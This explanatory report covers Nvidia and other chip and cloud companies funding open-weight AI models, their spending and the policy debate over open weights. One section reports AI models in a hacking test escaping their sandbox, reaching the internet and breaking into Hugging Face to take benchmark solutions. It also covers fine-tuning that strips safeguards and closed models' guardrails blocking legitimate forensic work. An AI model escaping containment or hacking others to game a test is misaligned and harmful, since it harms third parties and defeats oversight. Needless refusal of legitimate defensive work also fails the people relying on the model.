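# Hardware vendors as funders of open-weight AI models, and their influence on safety norms

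## Chips, clouds and downloadable models

Hardware vendors sell accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, or the systems built around them. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Cloud providers rent out computers, including accelerators, over the internet. Several companies of both kinds now also build AI models, or pay others to build them, and publish the models for anyone to download and run.

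Nvidia is the most visible hardware vendor funding open-weight models. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from its data center business.

Why do chip and cloud companies pay for models and then give them away? A common answer is that the free model is a complement, a product that raises demand for another when it becomes cheaper or better. How does their money affect safety practices, meaning the testing, documents and restrictions that come with a model? And could these companies, which supply the machines that large models run on, limit proliferation, meaning the spread of a capable model to users whom nobody has selected and nobody can cut off?

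### One model's route from chip to user

Nemotron 3 Super, a language model that Nvidia released in early 2026, can illustrate the whole supply chain because Nvidia was involved in nearly every stage.

Nvidia designs its accelerators, but contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips, and other firms supply the memory and assemble the servers. Nvidia has to book all this far ahead. Its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a securities filing. Nvidia's work on models also affects its hardware design. In *Open Secret*, an article about its Nemotron models, the company says this work led to the discovery of NVFP4, a way of storing numbers in four bits that now influences the design of its future systems.

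Finished accelerators go into data centers. Some users run their own accelerators, and others rent them from a cloud provider. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is shipping to CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialize in renting out accelerators, and to the general-purpose clouds of Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its weights, the numerical values it learns from examples during training, determine what that output is. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters, about 12.7 billion of which are active at each step, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), doing much of the arithmetic in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. The first 20 trillion tokens covered a broad range of material, and the last 5 trillion came from higher-quality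 data. Nvidia then trained the model on worked examples, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Nvidia did some of that scoring with a version of Qwen3, a model whose weights its Chinese competitor Alibaba publishes for free.

Nvidia then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026) said the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data.

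Running a downloaded model, known as inference, requires software that loads the weights and schedules the work on a chip. Nvidia measured the speed of Nemotron 3 Super on its B200 accelerators with two such programs, the open-source vLLM and its own TensorRT-LLM. On long outputs, it reported up to 2.2 times the throughput of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and up to 7.5 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Part of the larger figure probably comes from number formats, since Nvidia ran the Alibaba model with 16-bit weights and the OpenAI model with 4-bit ones. A lighter program, llama.cpp, runs Nemotron models on Nvidia's consumer graphics cards, which are used in gaming PCs.

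The final user may not know any of this. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, has been connecting Nemotron models to a platform where security analysts build their own AI agents, and a project led by University College London used Nemotron data and techniques to make a model that reasons in English and Welsh.

Developers also use open models to build new ones. In October 2026 Nvidia published Nemotron 3.5 Super, which it built from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super and trained using the outputs of a larger Nemotron model. To improve the new model's command of Indian languages, Nvidia used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to translate English documents and grade the translations. This produced about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 languages, far more than the model needed. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia promises to release the whole collection for other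 developers. A single downloaded model can contain the work of several companies in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for its behaviour.

### What "open" covers

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, described several arrangements in between, including access only for vetted researchers and staged releases, in which a developer releases more components as it learns about the risks. According to an OECD count in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open weight models*, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose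 models that others adapt) in 2025.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot lawfully or practically share may stay private, as long as the developer describes it fully.

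Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super as it stood before and after its final training, along with several compressed versions, some of the training data, many of the reinforcement-learning exercises and a recipe for repeating the process. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model as fully open. It is less clear whether it would pass the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires an account of all the training data and permission to use the model for any purpose.

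Releasing data and code along with the weights matters for safety research because outsiders can then check what a model learned from and how, as well as run and alter it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open-weight models depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

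### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are files that can fit on an ordinary external drive. At two bytes per parameter, Nemotron 3 Super takes up about 240 gigabytes. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who already have the files can keep using them and share them by other means. The French developer Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B's weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

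In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

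Users can also change the models they download. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which can add skills or remove safety behaviour, and it costs far less than training from scratch. Guardrails are refusals, filters and other measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Anyone who runs the weights can switch off those outside the model, such as a filter on its answers. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that resistance to tampering can at best make this onerous. They report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

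Users also get past closed models' refusals with clever prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken the safeguards. Developers' loss of control over open-weight models also has benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer, and the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best of its day.

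Copying a large model is much easier than running it. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers, which is why suppliers are part of this discussion. A control point is a place in the supply chain where a company or government could block, set conditions on or observe the use of AI. Candidates include the sale of accelerators, the rental of cloud computers and the hosting of weights. A customer check is a supplier's duty to find out who is buying or renting a product and what they intend to use it for.

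Developers record their precautions in two main kinds of document. A model card accompanies a model and states its uses, training, test results and limits. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Such frameworks often include risk thresholds. In one common scheme, a "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome and a "yellow line" gives early warning that a developer should tighten its measures. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody had yet drawn up thresholds specifically for open-weight models. These models presumably need a wider safety margin before release, because their developers cannot add protections afterward.

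*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large differences between developers' practices and no commonly adopted standards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. An ability that worries a closed developer today may therefore soon be available in a downloadable model.

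### How the companies earn

The table sorts the principal firms by their main source of income, which partly indicates what each stands to gain from a free model.

| Main source of income from AI computing | Companies | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Selling accelerators and systems | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Nvidia also develops models and backs data centers; Intel also runs chip factories |
| Renting out computers, including accelerators of their own design | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei | Google and Microsoft also buy from Nvidia; Huawei also sells accelerators; Google and Alibaba publish major open-weight models |
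| Selling or using models, with computing mostly bought or rented | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Meta also designs some accelerators for its own use |

IBM sells computers that contain its own accelerators, runs a cloud and publishes the Granite family of open-weight models. It is a borderline example of a hardware vendor that funds such models, because AI chips bring in a much smaller share of its income than of Nvidia's.

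Developers in the same group can differ in whether they publish weights. Among those that mostly buy or rent their computing, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax release nearly all their weights, Anthropic releases none, and OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, as The Decoder observed.

Rivals also trade with one another. Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its quarterly revenue, slightly more than half, from customers it calls hyperscale, the companies with the largest data centers. Google competes with Nvidia through its TPUs but also rents out Nvidia's systems. In China, Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators and offers them through its cloud. DeepSeek reportedly trained one model on Ascend chips alone, although according to other reports it was still using Nvidia's. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center accelerators in China for its next quarter.

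The overlap may soon extend to hosting. On September 3, 2026, Huang, a founder of Nvidia, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) says the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. Huang promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it, and that the site would continue to support open models from every developer. Others will probably have to keep that promise, because Huang had stepped down as chief executive by the time Nvidia reported its results on November 17, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, was interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

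The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The review runs alongside an older antitrust investigation into Nvidia's wider practices, which *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes as years long.

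## What hardware and cloud companies have paid for

Hardware vendors and cloud providers support open-weight models by building their own, giving money or chips to outside groups, buying shares in developers, developing models with partners, and hosting or tuning models for free. The cost is usually hard to find because it is part of larger budgets for research, cloud computing or investment. Nvidia discloses some useful figures, but they need careful reading.

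### Nemotron since 2023

Nvidia released its first Nemotron models, called Nemotron-3 8B, in November 2023. They had 8 billion parameters and were aimed at companies building chatbots and question-answering tools. In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model intended largely for writing training data for other models. Despite their names, these early models do not belong to the Nemotron 3 family of 2025 or the Nemotron 4 family due in 2027.

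In March 2025, Nvidia released its first Llama Nemotron models, which were modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. By August it was again releasing models of its own design, such as the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2, along with much of the training data.

The Nemotron 3 series began in December 2025. Its models use a mixture-of-experts design, which means they contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, has 512 experts in each expert layer and activates 22 of them per token. Because only a small share of its parameters are active at once, the model costs much less to run than its total size suggests.

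| Release | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | Training data, reinforcement-learning software |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120.6 billion | 12.7 billion | Some training data, reinforcement-learning exercises, training recipe |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | Technical report on its design and training |
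| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 billion | | Datasets on tool use, finance, safety and other subjects |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion | |

The sizes of the three Nemotron 3 models come from their technical reports, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Some press accounts differ slightly. The Decoder, for instance, gave Super 128 billion parameters. Super and Ultra are both larger than Nvidia expected when it announced the family in December 2025, when it planned about 100 billion parameters for Super and 500 billion for Ultra.

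The December 2025 release came with 3 trillion tokens of data for training models to reason, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. Nvidia also published a dataset for testing the safety of AI agents and its reinforcement learning software, NeMo Gym and NeMo RL. With Nemotron 3 Super, it added the scoring model it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3, so other developers could reuse both the scorer and the exercises.

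Other developers bore part of the cost of these models. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super on more than 7 million worked examples. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, generated those examples. The developers of the three models had paid to train them and then given them away, much as Nvidia does with Nemotron.

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, released on October 15, 2026, can interpret images as well as text. Nvidia trained it on about 26 trillion tokens, according to *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026). Most of those tokens presumably date from the training of Nemotron 3 Super. The new training included 3.8 million examples and reinforcement learning in 100 openly available environments. Nvidia said the model was comparable to its largest reasoning models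 at a fifth of the size.

The Bolt model released the same day is for people who want to run an agent on their own computer. Nvidia compressed its weights to about two bits each, so its 74 billion parameters take up roughly 18.5 gigabytes and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia also planned a smaller Bolt model for wearables, car dashboards and household devices.

In November 2026 Nvidia published a chemistry dataset and recipes for adapting Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to scientific work. On December 1 it announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027, with a new architecture that Nvidia says will generate tokens five times faster. Outsiders cannot check that claim until Nvidia releases the weights. The same announcement included open models outside the Nemotron family for robots, self-driving vehicles and biology.

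### Where the $26 billion comes from

The figure of $26 billion over five years for open models comes from a March 2026 WIRED report, which cited a 2025 financial filing. Other outlets repeated the figure, often without saying what the filing covered.

The amount and the period match one line in Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. Nvidia listed $26 billion of commitments under multi-year cloud service agreements, which are contracts to rent computers from cloud providers. It expected to pay $1 billion in the rest of that fiscal year, $6 billion in each of the next two, $5 billion in the year after that, $4 billion in fiscal 2030 and $4 billion in later years.

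Nvidia expected to use those contracts for research and development in general and for DGX Cloud, its own service for renting out accelerators. Its description of them did not mention open models. The cloud providers could also cut or cancel some of the capacity, or sell it to others, and Nvidia would then owe less than the total. If WIRED took its figure from this line, the filing does not support the claim that all $26 billion was for open models.

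The claim has other support. According to The Decoder, Nvidia executives confirmed the plans in interviews with WIRED, and a later filing came closer to their account. In its quarterly report for the period ending July 26, 2026, Nvidia put its cloud service agreements at $29 billion and now described them as infrastructure for its autonomous vehicle software and for developing its open models, including Nemotron, the Cosmos models for simulating the physical world and the GR00T models for robots. Nvidia did not say how much of the total was for the open models and how much was for the vehicle software.

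The $29 billion covers rented computers, so it also excludes the salaries of Nvidia's researchers, the cost of machines that Nvidia owns and any money it gives to outside developers. Nvidia separately listed another $36 billion under agreements to rent capacity from cloud companies that buy its systems. That obligation shrinks as other customers take the capacity or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. Some of that capacity could go to open models too.

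By a rough calculation, these sums far exceed the cost of a single training run. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Nemotron 3 Super, with 12.7 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens, would require about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An accelerator sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, well below the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, would need about 530,000 hours. At $5 an hour, that would cost less than $3 million.

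The full cost of the model was certainly much higher, since this figure leaves out failed experiments, generated data, reinforcement learning and staff. Ultra is also more than four times as large. But Nvidia had committed about $6 billion a year to cloud computing, which would pay for much more than the final training runs of its published models.

Nvidia's commitment of $6 billion a year is about a third of the $18.5 billion it spent on all research and development in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The commitment is small compared with sales. At the pace of the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia takes in $29 billion in a little over three weeks.

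### Grants of money and chips

Nvidia's best-documented grant went to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes the Olmo language models with their training data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year project, led by Ai2, to build open models for scientific research. The foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia committed $77 million, including accelerator systems and software.

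Nvidia's contribution to Ai2's project is less than 0.3% of its $29 billion in cloud commitments, but it funds a different kind of model. Ai2 decides what to build and publishes enough for outsiders to reproduce the work, and public money also funds the project.

Other suppliers have supported open models with computing time. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends accelerators to researchers, and volunteers associated with the research group EleutherAI used it to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model published in 2021. CoreWeave supplied the machines for EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX a year later. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were among the largest openly available language models of their day. EleutherAI was then a loose collective that could hardly have paid commercial prices.

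### Shares in model developers

Nvidia spends far more on shares than on grants. It put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. Some of the recipients develop AI models and buy Nvidia's products, directly or through cloud providers.

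Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a larger figure, which counts $40.6 billion of marketable securities as part of Nvidia's spending on the shares of partners and customers. Much of that probably went into bonds, because in October 2025 publicly traded shares made up only $3.9 billion of the $58.8 billion that Nvidia held in cash equivalents and marketable securities. US government debt and corporate bonds made up most of the rest. The $17.5 billion is a better guide to what Nvidia invested in young companies, though it covers many that do not publish models.

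Nvidia has invested in two companies that have made open weights central to their business. It was already an investor in Mistral AI when it joined the company's €1.7 billion round in September 2025, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In October 2025 Nvidia led a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, an American startup that had promised to build open models able to compete with DeepSeek's.

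Nvidia has offered more to developers that keep their best models closed. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centers in Ohio that an affiliate of OpenAI will use. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults. In return for the guarantee, the site will run almost exclusively on Nvidia hardware. By July 2026 Nvidia had committed to another $25 billion of equity investments, partly in AI model developers, but it did not break down the total by company.

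Cloud providers also own shares in open-model developers. Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot AI for a stake of roughly 36% in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024. Moonshot later published Kimi K2, one of the models Nvidia used to generate training examples for Nemotron 3 Super. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in 2024, a small amount compared with the billions it has invested in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have each invested more in Anthropic than in any other outside model developer.

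### The Nemotron Coalition

On March 16, 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight companies would help it develop open models. Nvidia and Mistral would first build a base model on DGX Cloud, meaning a model that has not had its final training. Other members would contribute data, tests and expertise for the later training. Nvidia said the result would be open and form the basis of the Nemotron 4 family.

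| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image generation | Skill with images and other media |
| Cursor | AI tools for programmers | Performance requirements from real use, test datasets |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tool use, long reasoning, tests of agents |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Joint development of the base model |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in developing models |
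| Reflection AI | Open-weight models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Language and voice expertise |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and fine-tuning services | Collaboration on data |

In its announcement, Nvidia offers members a shared model to adapt for their products, trained on Nvidia's cloud service, and a say in which tasks it is trained to do well. The announcement mentions no cash, chips or shares in exchange for joining. Anyone can download the finished model, so members' advantage over other users is probably their influence on its development. Cursor, for example, can supply tests that reflect what its customers need from a coding model.

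Nvidia wrote that coalition members "may contribute" data, methods for testing models, research or staff, and it set no amounts. Many members had financial ties to Nvidia before the coalition began, through its investments in Mistral, Reflection, Perplexity, Thinking Machines and Cursor's developer. AMD had also invested in Thinking Machines.

The coalition's work reached the public before Nemotron 4. Nvidia says it built Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with the members, and by December 2026 it had added cybersecurity partners. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any one company did. That could matter if a jointly built model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, because Nvidia publishes the weights but several firms may have shaped the training.

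### Free hosting and tuning

Companies also pay to host models so that people can try them without renting or buying accelerators. When Nvidia launched the Llama Nemotron models in 2025, it offered members of its developer program free hosted access for development, testing and research. Companies that wanted to run Nvidia's packaged version of the models in a product needed NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a paid software suite.

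Nemotron 3 Super was also free to chat with through Nvidia and OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, while other providers charged about $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. Companies can tune Nemotron models with Nvidia's free software, but they generally have to find their own accelerators.

Buying Hugging Face, as Nvidia has agreed to do, would make it responsible for hosting on a much larger scale. Besides models, the site holds 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use it, according to Huang. Nvidia's own share of the files is small. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that the company had contributed more than 500 models and 250 datasets by September 2026. The $12.93 billion price is nearly half of Nvidia's $29 billion in cloud commitments, and most of the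 models it would help distribute were made by others.

Alibaba has run a comparable site, ModelScope, since 2022. Amazon and Microsoft mostly host open models as a business, charging customers to run them. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, was among the first cloud services to offer Nemotron 3 Nano.

### How other companies compare

The next table lists a substantial open release from each company, with Nvidia included for scale. Most of these companies release models often, and several have smaller or newer ones than those shown.

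| Company | Open release | Date | Size | Is its best model open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active | Yes, among its general language models |
| AMD | Instella | March 2025 | 3 billion | Yes; it does not sell a closed rival |
| Intel | Neural Chat | November 2023 | 7 billion | Yes; it does not sell a closed rival |
| Huawei | openPangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | 718 billion, 39 billion active | Its 2025 flagship was |
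| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | Early 2026 | Several sizes, including 122 billion, 10 billion active | No; it has kept its Max models closed |
| Google | Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Up to 31 billion | No; Gemini is closed |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 14 billion | No; its main MAI models are closed |
| Amazon | Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 120 million | No; Nova is closed |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | Up to 32 billion, 9 billion active | Yes, among its Granite language models |

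Nvidia has funded open models on a far larger scale than AMD or Intel. AMD trained Instella from scratch on its own accelerators, using about 4 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations rule, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super took about 25 times as much arithmetic. Intel spent even less than AMD on Neural Chat, which it made by fine-tuning a model that Mistral had trained. The AMD and Intel releases do show that the companies' chips can train language models.

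Huawei's role is closer to Nvidia's because its chip business also supports an open model. Huawei trained the 718-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips and then published the weights.

Companies that charge for access to their own models usually don't release the weights of their strongest ones. Google publishes Gemma in sizes that can run on a single accelerator and sells access to the more capable Gemini. Alibaba has published much larger open models but has still reserved some of its best for paying customers. IBM is an exception among the cloud providers because it publishes the main Granite models and earns its money from the software, consulting and computing around them.

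Of these companies, Amazon gives away the least capable general-purpose technology. Its Chronos-2 model forecasts quantities that change over time, such as sales or electricity demand, but cannot hold a conversation or write code. Amazon contributes to open language models mainly by renting out the machines that run other developers' models.

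## The vendors' case that open models make AI safer

Nvidia, Microsoft and other supporters of open-weight models argue that publishing weights makes AI safer as well as cheaper. They say outsiders can inspect a downloadable model and find faults its developer missed, and organizations under attack can run it privately and adapt it. They also say that a market with many suppliers has fewer single points of failure, and that countries and companies keep control of their own data. Domestic restrictions, they argue, would push users toward foreign models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Washington on July 28, 2026, "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026).

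### The letter of July 24

Most of this argument appears in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on July 24. US officials were then debating how to respond to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.

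The signers concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a ban. They ask the government to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They don't name any ability or test result at which a restriction would stop being premature. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits products that a company can withdraw, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model after someone demonstrates a serious harm with it.

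The signers also defend distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, as a widely used technique. They want governments to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial rules. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this defense the one surprising part of the letter. At least one signer, Nvidia, had a direct interest in distillation because it trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on examples that Chinese open-weight models generated. At the time, the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology.

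The letter had 25 signers on the first day, including IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that the two companies shared a sceptical view of open models. OpenAI nevertheless signed by July 25 (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*), and Google joined the same weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signers, including Amazon, AMD and Intel but not Anthropic. Signing doesn't commit a company to publish any models, so Google and OpenAI could join and still keep their strongest models closed.

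Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the company's position on July 27. He opposed a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. He rejected two of the signers' safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

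### What outsiders can inspect

Someone who uses a closed model through its developer's service can send it inputs and study the outputs. A researcher who has the weights can also measure what happens inside the model, change parts of it, and fine-tune it to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The researcher can repeat a test years later on the same version, because the developer cannot revoke access to that copy or change it. The letter's signers compare this with open-source software, where many programmers look for flaws in the same code.

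The comparison with open-source software works better for finding faults than for fixing them. A programmer can trace a bug to a line of source code and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. A tester may therefore show that a model gives dangerous help without learning why. Any repair to an open model also reaches only the users who choose to install it. Developers of closed models can give researchers deeper access too, although they choose the researchers and set the terms.

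Nvidia makes a somewhat different argument in its July 27 statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. It says an AI agent's safety depends on the whole system, including permissions, logs, guardrails and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This is a good reason to publish harnesses and security tools, but a weaker reason to publish weights, because outsiders can inspect and improve an open harness even when the model is closed.

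### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company used an open-weight model to work out what the agents had done. Nvidia cites the episode as evidence that defenders need open-weight models.

The attack began with a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software, one in a loader that could run remote code and one in a configuration template, which let the attacker run its own code on a Hugging Face machine. The attacker then took fuller control of that machine, collected credentials for cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It used many short-lived computing environments and kept moving the system that controlled them.

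The attacker accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models, datasets or applications. The company fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

At first Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skill on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The test environment was supposed to let the models install software packages but not reach the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the package system, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.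 In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach dates the first recovered action to July 9 and the entry into Hugging Face's systems to July 11. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13.

Hugging Face credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with detecting the intrusion. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the company's later technical report, its systems did not raise the severity of the alerts as they should have, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way.

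The security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct the attack. It first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands and working exploit code. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker or, in noze's summary, analyzing an exploit from launching one.

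The team then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The team used a version that Nvidia had compressed with its NVFP4 number format. Agents running on GLM 5.2 rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

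Nvidia's statement credits GLM 5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face's disclosure credits it only with the forensic analysis and describes the containment separately. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by vetting a capable model that they can run themselves.

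The episode shows that guardrails can block urgent, legitimate work and that an open-weight model can do that work instead. *The Batch Newsletter* carries a similar complaint from its writer's own team, but two anecdotes do not establish how often this happens. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved investigators might also have done the job equally well.

Closed models caused the break-in, which fits the letter's claim that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. But the break-in also supports the other side, because OpenAI had reduced those models' refusals for the test, and anyone could do the same to an equally capable open-weight model.

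### The same tools for attackers

The letter's signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The main objection is that publishing the weights gives attackers the same model, which they can use unmonitored and strip of any guardrail. Closed developers can instead offer their strongest models, with fewer refusals, to defenders they have vetted, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. The Next Web describes a similar Anthropic program, Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organizations early use of Anthropic's cyber models to find and fix flaws, but not the weights.

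The Hugging Face case also shows a weakness of vetted access, because OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program only after the intrusion. Such a program helps only defenders who enrol in time, and a small company or a foreign hospital may not qualify. Even approved users may have to send sensitive logs to an outside company. Closed developers could reduce these problems with wider enrolment and emergency approval. They can also suspend an approved user who turns out to be an attacker.

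The effect of a release depends largely on what attackers could get without it. If they already have equally good tools, another open model mostly helps defenders, since defenders are the ones who obey usage policies. If the new model is much better than anything attackers could otherwise get, its release strengthens both sides, and the result depends on which side can act faster.

Whether open models make AI safer may depend on the field. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it, though many users will be slow to install the repair. Anthropic's Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter and the Alliance's statement take their examples of defence from cybersecurity and do not address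 this objection.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

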